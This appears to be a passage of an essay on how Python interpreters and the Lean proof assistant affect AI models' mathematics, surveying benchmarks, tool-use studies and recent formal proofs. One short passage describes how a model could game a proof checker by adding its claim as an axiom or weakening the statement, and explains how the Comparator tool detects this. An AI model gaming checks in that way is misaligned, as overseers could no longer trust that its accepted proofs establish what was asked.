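Some of the damage is expected, because a model that already gives the correct option a 99% probability has little room to improve. Zhao and colleagues compared each starting probability with the average after tool use in similar cases. When the model started above that average, 15.3% of calls moved the correct option from above 50% to below it. Shuffling the observed changes among questions of similar difficulty produced such a drop in 10.2% of cases. Starting confidence and difficulty could therefore account for about two-thirds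 of the drops, but the remaining third needs another explanation.

Their explanation is that models give outside evidence too much weight. They treat the final belief as a weighted average of the model's view and the tool's, on the scale of log-odds. If η is the model's log-odds for the correct answer, ν is what the evidence suggests and λ is the weight of the evidence, the result is

(1 − λ)η + λν.

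Suppose a model is 95% sure of the correct answer, which is odds of 19 to 1, and the evidence supports 80%, or 4 to 1. Equal weights give odds of √(19 · 4), about 8.7 to 1, so the model ends up 90% sure. Any weight on the weaker evidence lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, so the best value of λ, the weight on the evidence, is zero.

That conclusion depends on averaging. If the evidence were independent of the model's reasoning, and both started from even odds, Bayes' rule would give combined odds of 76 to 1, or a probability of 98.7%. A less reliable second source of evidence can therefore still be useful. How much it adds depends largely on whether the program tests the answer in a new way or repeats the model's assumptions.

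In another experiment, the researchers took questions that a model answered correctly and confidently without help, but had got wrong after using a tool. They added a short false clue to each question and varied only how they introduced it. When they presented the clue as a tool's report, it changed the answer in 49.8% of cases, averaged over the three models. A warning that tools can be wrong cut this to 19.1%. The clue changed the most answers, 69.2%, when they presented it as something the model's "earlier reasoning may have overlooked", so the models' tendency to revise correct answers isn't specific to tools.

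### Whether the two findings clash

Xu and colleagues mostly describe models that are wrong and reject a correct result, while Zhao and colleagues describe models that abandon a correct answer because of a tool call. The same model could do both on different questions, and the second study contains signs of this. GPT-5 classified the tool's evidence as contradicting the model's answer in 34.3% of 5,725 wrong answers given after tool use. In those cases, the model may have given the tool's output too little weight.

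The studies also gave the models opposing instructions about relying on tools. Zhao and colleagues required tool use and told the models to verify facts and calculations with tools rather than guess. Xu and colleagues told one family of models that the output was "only auxiliary" and that they could choose whether to believe it. The questions differed too. Zhao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where a model can calculate correctly and still pick the wrong option, as happened with C(85, 82). Xu and colleagues used mathematics problems with open answers, where the program often returns the answer itself. A direct test would give the same models the same questions under both prompts.

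The remedies are more alike than the diagnoses, since both use confidence to decide what to believe. Zhao and colleagues have a model answer once with tools and once without, then give more weight to the answer with the more settled probabilities. Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 57.3% on the multiple-choice questions with this method, compared with 53.6% for choosing at random when the two answers differed. The gain was smaller on 170 contest problems with open answers, from 32.0% to 33.7%.

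Confidence is less useful for a theoretical question. A model can have high confidence in its code and get a correct output but still have proved very little, as with the test of ab = ba in a single group.

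## Programs that check a proof

A Python script can test ab = ba only in particular groups. Suppose again that combining any element of a group with itself gives the identity. This loop tests nine such groups, with between 1 and 256 elements:

```python
for k in range(9):
    group = range(2**k)   # combined with ^, bitwise "exclusive or"
    print(all(a ^ b == b ^ a for a in group for b in group))
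```

It prints True nine times and leaves infinitely many groups untested. A short file in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, covers them all:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem commutes {G : Type} [Group G] (h : ∀ x : G, x * x = 1)
    (a b : G) : a * b = b * a := by
  have inv (x : G) : x⁻¹ = x := inv_eq_of_mul_eq_one_left (h x)
  calc a * b = (a * b)⁻¹ := (inv (a * b)).symm
    _ = b⁻¹ * a⁻¹ := mul_inv_rev a b
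    _ = b * a := by rw [inv, inv]
```

Everything from "theorem" to the first ":=" is the statement. G is any group, h is the assumption that x · x is the identity (which Lean writes as 1) for every x, and the claim is that a · b = b · a for any a and b. The rest is the proof, which derives that every element is its own inverse and then follows the same steps as the earlier proof on paper.

The file contains no particular group or elements, so no step can depend on an example, and a check that takes seconds can therefore cover infinitely many cases.

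Each step also needs a justification. Here, mul_inv_rev is a theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which contains more than 200,000 theorems. It works like a function that takes two elements a and b and returns a proof that (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹. In Lean a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in other languages, and a proof is a program of that type. Lean checks the proof by confirming that every function receives the type of input it requires. Reasoning in comments and then printing "C" can't work here, because Lean also ignores comments and would find no proof.

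### Attempt, error, revision

If the assumption is changed to x · x · x = 1, Lean stops at the line that starts with "have", because the new assumption doesn't give x⁻¹ = x. A model that reads the error could replace the line with x⁻¹ = x · x, which does follow. The next line then fails, because it relies on a · b being its own inverse. No revision will succeed, since the group of 27 matrices is a counterexample, but Lean reports only that this attempt failed. A Python search for a counterexample would be more useful at that point.

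When the claim is true, the usual cycle is:

1. Write the statement in Lean, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts this with a warning, which confirms that the statement is at least valid code.
2. Write a proof, or an outline of smaller claims that each end in "sorry".
3. Run Lean and read the errors. Typical ones are a theorem name that doesn't exist, an input of the wrong type, or a goal that the proof left open.
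4. Revise and run it again, until no errors and no "sorry" remain.

*MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built around this cycle, in which a mathematician chooses the strategy and models fill in the outline. In a test of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) on 21 problems, the models succeeded roughly twice as often when they wrote a proof in words before turning it into Lean as when they started from the formal statement.

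### What acceptance means

Commands such as "rw", which rewrites an expression using a known equation, are programs that assemble pieces of a proof. They can be complicated and may contain bugs, so Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, a much smaller program that checks every step against fixed rules. If a model's mistake or a bug in a command produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote the proof. The kernel could also have a bug, but a second kernel, written separately, can check the same proof.

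A model could still cheat by adding the claim as a new axiom or by changing the statement to something easier. A tool called Comparator guards against both by taking the statement from a separate file and checking that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only Lean's three standard axioms. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public benchmark of hard problems, uses it to check submissions.

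None of this shows that the statement means what its author intended. In the example above, replacing "Group" with "CommGroup" makes the theorem assume its own conclusion, because a CommGroup is a group in which ab = ba. Lean's kernel then correctly accepts the one-line proof "mul_comm a b".

Other mismatches are harder to see. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that a − b ≥ 0 for all natural numbers a and b, even though the statement is false for the ordinary subtraction its writer may have meant.

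The question about the wealthy CEO is a small case of the same problem. Anyone who writes a formal statement has to choose the formula that matches an English sentence, and Lean would accept all four options as well-formed statements. Proof assistants therefore remove the limit on checking cases, but they don't check the translation from words to formulas.

### Two hundred graduate-level problems

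In *FormalProofBench*, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how well models produce such proofs. They took 200 problems, mostly at graduate level, from textbooks and qualifying exams, and gave each model the problem in words and in Lean. The model had up to 40 turns, in which it could search Mathlib, run Lean code and read the errors, and submit a final proof. The proof counted only if the kernel accepted it.

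People with long experience of Lean wrote the formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each. Even so, the paper's sample problem shows how easily the code can differ from the wording. It concerns a rule μ that gives every set in some collection a non-negative size. The size of two non-overlapping sets combined is the sum of their sizes, and the sizes shrink to 0 along any shrinking sequence of sets with no point common to all of them. The task is to prove that sizes also add up for an infinite sequence of non-overlapping sets.

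The printed formal version omits "non-negative" and lets μ take any real value. The theorem is still true, but its proof needs an extra step. A sum with infinitely many positive and negative terms can depend on their order, and Lean's infinite sum requires that it doesn't. The same argument works for the sets in any order, so the sum meets this requirement. The omission only makes the problem harder, because a proof of the broader statement also proves the exercise. An extra assumption would have been worse, since a model could then get credit for proving less than the exercise asks.

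Some of the results were:

| Model | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 33.5% | $1.34 | 67 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.5% | $1.26 | 166 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 17.0% | $0.89 | 84 minutes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (non-thinking) | 8.0% | $0.12 | 62 minutes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 4.0% | $0.10 | 24 minutes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 3.0% | $0.13 | 63 minutes |

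These models date from late 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do a year later.

The models that ran more code tended to solve more problems. Ravi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, which lets a model work towards a valid proof, whereas weaker attempts often got stuck searching Mathlib for theorems that don't exist. They call the correlation "positive but modest" where they plot it, but strong in their conclusion. The plot supports the weaker description, because it has only 13 models and two of them fit the trend badly. GPT-5 came fourth with very few runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and came second to last.

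Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that running code caused the success, because a model's skill could explain both the number of runs and the score. A model that knows Lean well writes nearly valid proofs, so it has a reason to keep running them and fixing their small errors. A model that doesn't know how to start may keep searching because it has nothing to run.

The comparison is also between models that differ in many other ways. For any single model, more runs could even be correlated with less success, since hard problems take more attempts. As with the PYMATH results, a fair test would limit how often the same model can run code.

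Lean's feedback probably makes a difference. Lean rejects a proof whose mathematics is sound if a single name is misremembered, and running the code is the obvious way to find the mistake.

### Algebra at the edge of the library

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, November 2025) tested models without that feedback on abstract and commutative algebra, where problems are about structures and rarely involve calculation. The benchmark has three sets: 150 undergraduate exercises (FATE-M), 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate courses (FATE-H), and 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond (FATE-X). The model had to write each proof in one go, without running it, but got 64 attempts per problem.

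DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialized in Lean, solved 62.7% of FATE-M, 3% of FATE-H and none of FATE-X. OpenAI's o3, a general model, solved 51.3% of FATE-M and matched those results on the other two sets. No other model did better on the two harder sets, FATE-H and FATE-X. PhD students and postdocs in algebra solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they received and 21% of the FATE-X problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and had two and a half hours for five problems.

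Most of the models first wrote out a proof in words, and experts graded those proofs for four models. These models produced a correct proof in words on a single attempt far more often than they produced a correct Lean proof in 64 attempts, so the zeros don't mean that the models had no idea how to prove anything. The most common errors in translating the proofs into Lean were using theorems that Mathlib doesn't contain and making mistakes in Lean itself, both of which an error message would reveal. The least common error was departing from the model's own argument.

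FormalProofBench let models see error messages, and its best score was ten times the best on FATE-H, but the models and problems were different, so the gap can't show how much the feedback helped. If feedback does repair the translation, it helps most when the model already has an argument to express.

The library matters most on FATE-X. In 38% of its problems, the statement uses definitions that Mathlib lacked, an average of 2.4 new ones per problem. One example is the Gorenstein ring, a standard object in commutative algebra. Jiang and colleagues supplied the definitions, but a new definition comes with no theorems. An algebraist writing on paper can cite a well-known property of Gorenstein rings without proving it, but a model working in Lean has to state and prove that property first, and the proof may need further facts that are also missing. FormalProofBench avoids this difficulty by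 including only problems whose statement and proof both fit within Mathlib.

A model can also fail to prove a formal statement for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 produced an accepted proof on every attempt for two theorems about numerical methods for differential equations when it had a well-formed statement. It failed when the statement was written for an incompatible version of the software.

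### What OpenAI's formal proofs cover

By September 2026, models could formalize proofs at the frontier of research. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, released as a written paper and a Lean file, that a solution to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where it breaks down, in finite time. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Willison (2026) in a piece of the same title, AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it.

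The written proof and the Lean proof need not contain the same argument. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that they don't, and that the Lean check therefore gives no confidence in the written proof. This objection is separate from whether the formal statement is right. If it is right, a proof that Lean accepts settles the problem, whatever the paper contains. But mathematicians usually learn from the paper, and they can't assume that Lean has checked the steps they are reading.

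Hansen also proves that no general procedure can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose. The problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can do in every case. This result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't prevent a person from judging whether a particular statement is right.

Reading the statement is often much less work than reading the proof. For ten results that OpenAI released in August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to check, compared with 249 pages of mathematics.

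OpenAI released results on 372 more problems in October. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promises formalizations of "many of the proofs". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Four days after the release, they noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That month OpenAI also withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. None of the three had a formal proof, and the kernel would have caught the error if they had.

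In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which means that multiplying two large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. A script can run a fast algorithm and count its operations, but no number of tests can rule out a faster, undiscovered one. To show that none exists, the proof has to cover every possible algorithm.

For that reason, the formal definition of an algorithm matters a great deal. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) read the statement that OpenAI prepared for Comparator. The statement defines an algorithm as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one step, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. The exponent is the limit of how slowly the number of steps can grow with n. The theorem gives 9/4 over every field (a number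 system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the fractions).

The paper claims somewhat more than Lean checked. It also covers algorithms that use division, though Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. It also gives a bound for each matrix size, which the formal proof doesn't include. For n × n matrices, an algorithm needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, or 15,812 for n = 100.

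*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 5 December 2026) reports rebuilding the formal proof, which runs to about 258,000 lines. Two separately written kernels accepted it, with no "sorry" placeholders and no added axioms. The audit also found that one theorem in the paper relies on companion papers, while the Lean version proves the result it needs from scratch, because the kernel does not accept a citation as proof.

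A companion result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The standard fast method takes about N log N operations for N samples, where an operation is a weighted sum of two earlier values. OpenAI proved that the true minimum is close to N√(log N). Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that the formal proof shows both that a method comes arbitrarily close to this count and that no method can beat it by more than a constant factor. OpenAI did not formalize the paper's further conclusion about multiplying polynomials.

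A blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt this proof in about four hours, then changed the exponent of the logarithm in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3. The check correctly rejected the altered statement. Such a test can expose a checker that accepts anything, but only someone who read the definitions would have noticed if an operation had been defined incorrectly.

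## What scores with and without Python show about the strongest models

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, but many published scores for the strongest models come from grading only the final answer. Developers sometimes run the same test with and without tools, though the gap between the two scores may not be an accurate measure of how much the tools help.

The gap between scores with and without Python doesn't measure how many answers the tools changed. If tools turn a share b of the answers from wrong to right and a share h from right to wrong, the gap is b − h. A gap of zero could therefore mean that the tools changed nothing, or that they helped on 10% of the problems and hurt on another 10%. Earlier experiments found changes in both directions, including a few problems that Lin and Xu's text-only model solved and their model with code did not.

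The gap also depends on the share of problems the model gets wrong without tools, because b can't be larger than that share, and on whether calculation would fix those mistakes.

### Python on contests meant for pen and paper

When xAI released Grok 4, it reported higher scores with Python than without it on the AIME and the HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. In 2025 Epoch AI, which xAI had commissioned to evaluate the model, advised readers to disregard the scores with Python. Contest organizers write these problems for people working by hand and don't intend them to stay hard for someone who can program.

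The sums of three cubes were an extreme case, since a short script replaces the whole argument. Problem 9 from the same AIME shows a milder and probably more common effect. The parabola y = x² − 4 turns 60° counterclockwise around the origin, and the task is to find where the old and new curves meet in the fourth quadrant (to the right of the vertical axis and below the horizontal one). Models usually apply the rotation formula, substitute one equation into the other and get

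3x⁴ + 2√3·x³ − 25x² − 6√3·x + 40 = 0.

A clever contestant notices that the parabola is symmetric, so rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3·x. A point where the parabola crosses this line does not move under the reflection, so it lies on both the original parabola and the rotated one. Its x-coordinate satisfies x² + √3·x − 4 = 0, whose positive root is (√19 − √3)/2, or about 1.31.

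With Python, a model needs only the rotation formula and one call to a root-finder. The four solutions are about −3.05, −1.56, 1.31 and 2.14, and only 1.31 is positive and puts the point below the x-axis. The model doesn't have to find the reflection or solve the equation by hand, which are much of what the contest tests.

Epoch AI's objection is about what the score means, so it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the intersection point. An AIME score with Python does show how well the model uses Python, but it can't be compared with the scores of human contestants or of models without code. The objection also applies to some research on code execution. For example, ReTool's lead over its text-only version on the AIME partly reflects how much easier code makes such problems.

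In a footnote to *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI also warns against directly comparing results with tools to results without them. GPT‑5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 without tools. It missed fewer than two of the 30 problems on average, so Python could have raised its score by at most 5.4 points.

According to The Day After AI's *OpenAI GPT-5 Pro Scores 100% on AIME 2025 Math Exam*, GPT-5 Pro solved every problem with Python. GPT-5 Pro also reasons for longer than GPT-5, so the difference between 94.6% and 100% doesn't isolate the effect of the code.

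### A gap of one answer

ArXivMath is a harder test from MathArena, a project that evaluates models on mathematics. Each month the project turns results from the abstracts of new research papers into questions with a single checkable answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored 90.8% on the June 2026 questions without tools and 91.3% with them.

The model tried each of the 49 questions four times in each condition, so the scores correspond to 178 and 179 correct answers out of 196. Even if all the attempts were independent, chance would typically move the difference between the scores by about 3 percentage points in either direction. The true effect of the tools could therefore be zero, or several points up or down.

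Differences between models were much larger. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 66.0%. Access to an interpreter does not explain the gap between Gemini and Opus 5 on these questions.

There are two obvious explanations for such a small gap. Opus 5 may calculate so well in words that an interpreter has little to add, or its score may simply be too close to 100% for a gap to show. One way to allow for the ceiling is to ask what share of the failures the tools removed. If N is the score without tools and T the score with them, both in percent, this is

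(T − N) / (100 − N).

For Opus 5 on ArXivMath, the share is one failure in 18, or about 6%. For GPT-5.5 in Snopov and Magai's SageMath study, where weaker models often gained more, it is 23%. So the ceiling may not be the whole explanation, although 18 failures is a very small sample. The choice of questions probably matters too. Snopov and Magai kept problems on which a computer algebra system looked useful, while MathArena filters for questions that are self-contained, non-trivial and verifiable.

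There is good evidence that models have become better at calculating in words. One HMMT problem picks two points at random inside a regular hexagon and asks for the probability that the line through them meets a pair of opposite edges. The elegant official solution solves a similar problem for triangles, uses the result for rectangles, and uses that for the hexagon. Grok 4 instead described every line by coordinates and worked out a fourfold integral. No other model MathArena had tested at the time could solve the problem. Epoch AI attributes Grok 4's progress on such contests to carrying out longer calculations more reliably.

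On contests like these, better calculation also brings scores close to the ceiling. The numbers are small enough to work with by hand, so a model that calculates as reliably as a careful person has little to gain from Python. It may still fail at much longer calculations. On Koplow and colleagues' task, which required thousands of evaluations, Opus 4.8 almost always failed without code and almost always succeeded with it. To find out how much calculation a model can do without an interpreter, researchers have to keep making the calculation longer while keeping the reasoning the same, as Gao and colleagues did with GSM-Hard.

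RiemannBench, a private problem set from Surge AI, leaves more room for improvement than ArXivMath. Its problems come from mathematics professors, graduate students and former olympiad medalists with PhDs. They require long theoretical reasoning, but each has a single closed-form answer that a program can check. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Opus 4.8 scored 34% and Mythos 5 scored 55%. But the set has only 25 problems, so each counts for 4 percentage points, and a modest effect of tools would be hard to distinguish from luck.

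### When "tools" includes a search engine

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, difficult enough to challenge specialists. Anthropic reports these scores, in percent:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 | 19 |

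The gap is much larger than on ArXivMath, and it didn't shrink from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 even though the score without tools rose by 6.5 points. This difference can't be credited specifically to Python, because besides code execution, Opus 5 had web search, a tool that fetches web pages, and a way to call tools from within a program.

A search engine, unlike an interpreter, can supply facts that the model couldn't have worked out. The exam's designers tried to write questions that a quick search wouldn't answer, but a longer search may still find a relevant theorem, a measured value, or even the answer itself. Anthropic therefore blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had Opus 4.8 check the transcripts for answers taken from such sources, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

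A developer would have to run the exam four times to separate the effects of code and search: with no tools, with code alone, with search alone and with both. The fourth run is necessary because the tools can work together, for instance when a model looks up a formula and then evaluates it. The developer would also have to split the results by subject, since a gain in history or chemistry is weak evidence of a gain in mathematics.

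### FrontierMath, where Python is always available

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that would take a researcher in the right field several hours, or several days for the hardest ones. Some require heavy computation in number theory or analysis, while others are abstract questions in areas such as category theory. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a test in which the model can run Python as it works, for up to 30 seconds per call, with nothing carried over between calls. The model has a limit of a million tokens, and once it reaches 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message.

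The model submits its answer as a Python function called answer(), which also has 30 seconds to run, so the model can leave the last part of the calculation to the grader's computer. A version without code would need a different prompt and a different way to submit answers.

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection, and that Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%. All these models used Epoch AI's standard setup, so access to Python can't explain the differences in their scores. The newer models may still use Python better, which would be progress in using the tool rather than in theoretical argument.

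Comparisons over time are less certain because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed another 7. A model tested before then could have lost marks for correct answers.

A FrontierMath score therefore measures what a model can do with an interpreter, which is how a mathematician would probably use the model. It can't show how well the model would do without one or, because only the final answer counts, whether the model could prove that answer.

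### Olympiad proofs without an interpreter

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) comes closer to testing theory, because contestants must write proofs. In 2025, models that did well on short-answer contests often did badly on it. Grok 4 averaged 88% over the AIME, the HMMT and a mock AIME, but MathArena's judges gave it only 12% on the IMO. Many of its responses gave little more than a final answer. A prompt that xAI had used in training produced fuller solutions and raised the score to 21%, but no solution earned more than 3 points out of 7. IMO problems are also harder, so the lower scores aren't entirely due to the proof requirement.

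Epoch AI suggests a reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and it can't easily check a proof written in ordinary language.

Unreleased models did far better that summer. OpenAI and Google both announced results equivalent to 35 points out of 42. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher quoted by ZME Science, said OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with "no tools or internet", and wrote its proofs in natural language. It solved five of the six problems.

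A year later, Claude Opus 5 got full marks on the 2026 problems without tools. Anthropic asked it for rigorous, self-contained proofs. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and three judge models accepted all 24. Two of the judges were Claude models, which might have favoured Opus 5, but human experts also graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7, for a total of 42. A gold medal required 29. The model's training data ended in May, before the July contest, so it can't have memorized published solutions.

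Opus 5 had up to 256,000 tokens for each proof and ran out on only one. For that proof, Anthropic sampled another attempt at a lower reasoning effort.

These results show that a model doesn't need an interpreter to write olympiad proofs. They reveal less about how the model finds those proofs, because a model without tools can still calculate at great length in words. A geometry problem that a person solves by drawing one extra line may also be solvable with pages of coordinate calculations, and that proof is just as valid. A perfect score without Python is therefore evidence that a model can write proofs, but not necessarily that it has the conceptual insight a short proof requires.

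We also can't tell from a test without tools whether tools helped during training. A model like Opus 5 may have learned some of its habits by running programs, even if it writes none during an olympiad.

IMProofBench tests research-level proofs, which go beyond olympiad material. GPT-5.4 produced complete solutions to an estimated 49% of its tasks with tools available. Without a matching run that excludes tools, that figure doesn't show how many of the proofs depended on tools.

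### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Research mathematics provides another kind of evidence, because the methods are on record. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns how badly unique factorization fails. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way. If we allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, with a and b whole, 6 equals both 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further.

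An imaginary quadratic field is the number system formed by adding the square root of a negative number to the rational numbers. Each one has a finite class group, which measures how far unique factorization fails among the field's integers. The 5-torsion subgroup consists of the elements of the class group that give the identity when five copies are combined. It often contains only the identity, but it can have 5 elements, 25, or a higher power of 5.

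In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average size of this subgroup over all imaginary quadratic fields is exactly 2, and that the same holds for any other odd prime in place of 5. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved this for 3 in 1971. For 5, nobody had even proved that the average stays below some fixed number.

A program can easily collect data on this. Mathematicians usually order the fields by a number called the discriminant. There are 62 imaginary quadratic fields with a discriminant between −200 and 0. The 5-torsion subgroup has 5 elements in nine of them and one element in the other 53. The average is (53 + 9 · 5)/62, or about 1.58, which gives little hint of the true value. A longer list would come closer, but we can't prove what happens in the limit from a list of any length.

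Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the discovery to Cogentic, a system of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 and guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. 新智元's Chinese-language article *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that Cogentic first showed that the average grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the discriminant's size. It then proved that the average is bounded, then that it is greater than 1, and finally that it is exactly 2.

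The central idea starts with a small piece of algebra. Write the group operation as addition, so that an element x of the subgroup satisfies 5x = 0. Now give its double a name, y. The single condition 5x = 0 is equivalent to the pair

2x = y and 2y = −x,

because 2y is 4x, and 4x = −x means that 5x = 0. For the prime 3, the matching condition is 2x = −x, which has the same form. In this way Cogentic replaced one problem of degree 5 with two linked problems of degree 3, the degree that mathematicians already knew how to handle.

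The solutions of the linked problems were still hard to count because they don't form a regular grid, where the number of points can be estimated from a volume. Cogentic converted the count into a different one and used ergodic theory, which studies averages over long-running motions, to show that the remaining errors cancel.

An interpreter could not have done any of these steps by calculation. 新智元 describes agents that wrote competing proofs in natural language while other agents reviewed them, treating every step as wrong and every citation as false until proven otherwise. When a draft failed, the system kept any lemma that survived review and recorded the dead ends. The only computation the account reports came at the end, when Cogentic translated the main theorems into Lean and the proof assistant accepted them. The account mentions no numerical experiments, though the agents may have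 tried small cases.

Aletheia, the predecessor of another system that Pagano used, had a similar design. It works in natural language, and *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) lists Google Search and web browsing as its tools. A search engine can supply a theorem from another field, so a system that runs no code may still have outside help. Cogentic's reviewers also did some of what an interpreter does in other systems, by catching errors before other agents could build on them.

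The work that followed the theorem is better evidence of theoretical content than the theorem alone. Pagano worked out why the finished proof succeeded and turned the idea into a method for any odd prime. With that method, the agents found a new proof of Davenport and Heilbronn's theorem. They also proved that a positive share of quadratic fields have a class number (the size of the class group) divisible by 3, and improved the known bound for the prime 7. A pattern found by matching numbers, like GPT-5.5's formula with Motzkin numbers, doesn't come with a reason that someone could apply to other problems.

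### Comparing proofs with and without code

A high score without tools is enough to show that a model can prove theorems without them. To show that code adds nothing to proofs, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without code, on problems it sometimes fails. Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO, so that exam can't be used for this comparison, because tools could not have raised the score.

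The problems would have to be new, and mathematicians would have to confirm that no finite calculation settles them. Neither condition should include web search, and both should have the same token limit, since Snopov and Magai's models wrote far more text when they had tools. Human graders should mark the proofs against the same rubric without knowing which condition produced them. They should also read the programs, because a search that finds a counterexample helps the model's theoretical argument in a way that checking its arithmetic does not.

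Such a test would also have to be large. Suppose code changes the result on 15% of the problems, with 10% going from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. Code would then raise the score by 5 points, and researchers would need about 460 problems for an 80% chance of detecting that gain by the usual standards. Experts would have to grade more than 900 proofs, two for each problem. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had enough problems, but they used GPT-5 rather than experts to compare the solutions. Experts do grade the IMO, which has only six problems a year.
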